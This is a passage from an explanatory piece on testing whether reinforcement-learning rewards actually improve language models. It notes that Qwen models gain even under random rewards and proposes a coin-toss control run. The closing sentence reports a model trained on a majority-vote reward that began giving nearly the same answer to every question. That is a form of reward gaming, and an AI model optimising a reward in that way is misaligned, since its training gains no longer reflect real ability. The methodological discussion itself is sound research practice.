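The effect also depends on the model and the set-up. When Zhao and colleagues tried random rewards, training collapsed. Since Qwen models can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward, experiments on them alone are weak evidence that a new reward works. Shafayat and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Wilson and colleagues did all their full training runs on another Qwen model. Zuo and colleagues' results are more persuasive because they include gains on Llama and other model families.

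Experimenters can check for this with a control, like the second bar that did nothing in the experiment where mice pressed a bar to turn on a light. For a language model, the control is a second copy trained on the same problems for the same number of updates, but with rewards decided by coin toss. Only the difference between the two copies is evidence that the reward had an effect. The test problems should be newer than the model's training text, so that it can't have memorised them.

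A reward that beats the coin toss carries some useful information at that stage of training. Shafayat and colleagues' majority reward might well have passed this test after 400 updates, shortly before the model began giving nearly the same answer to every question.
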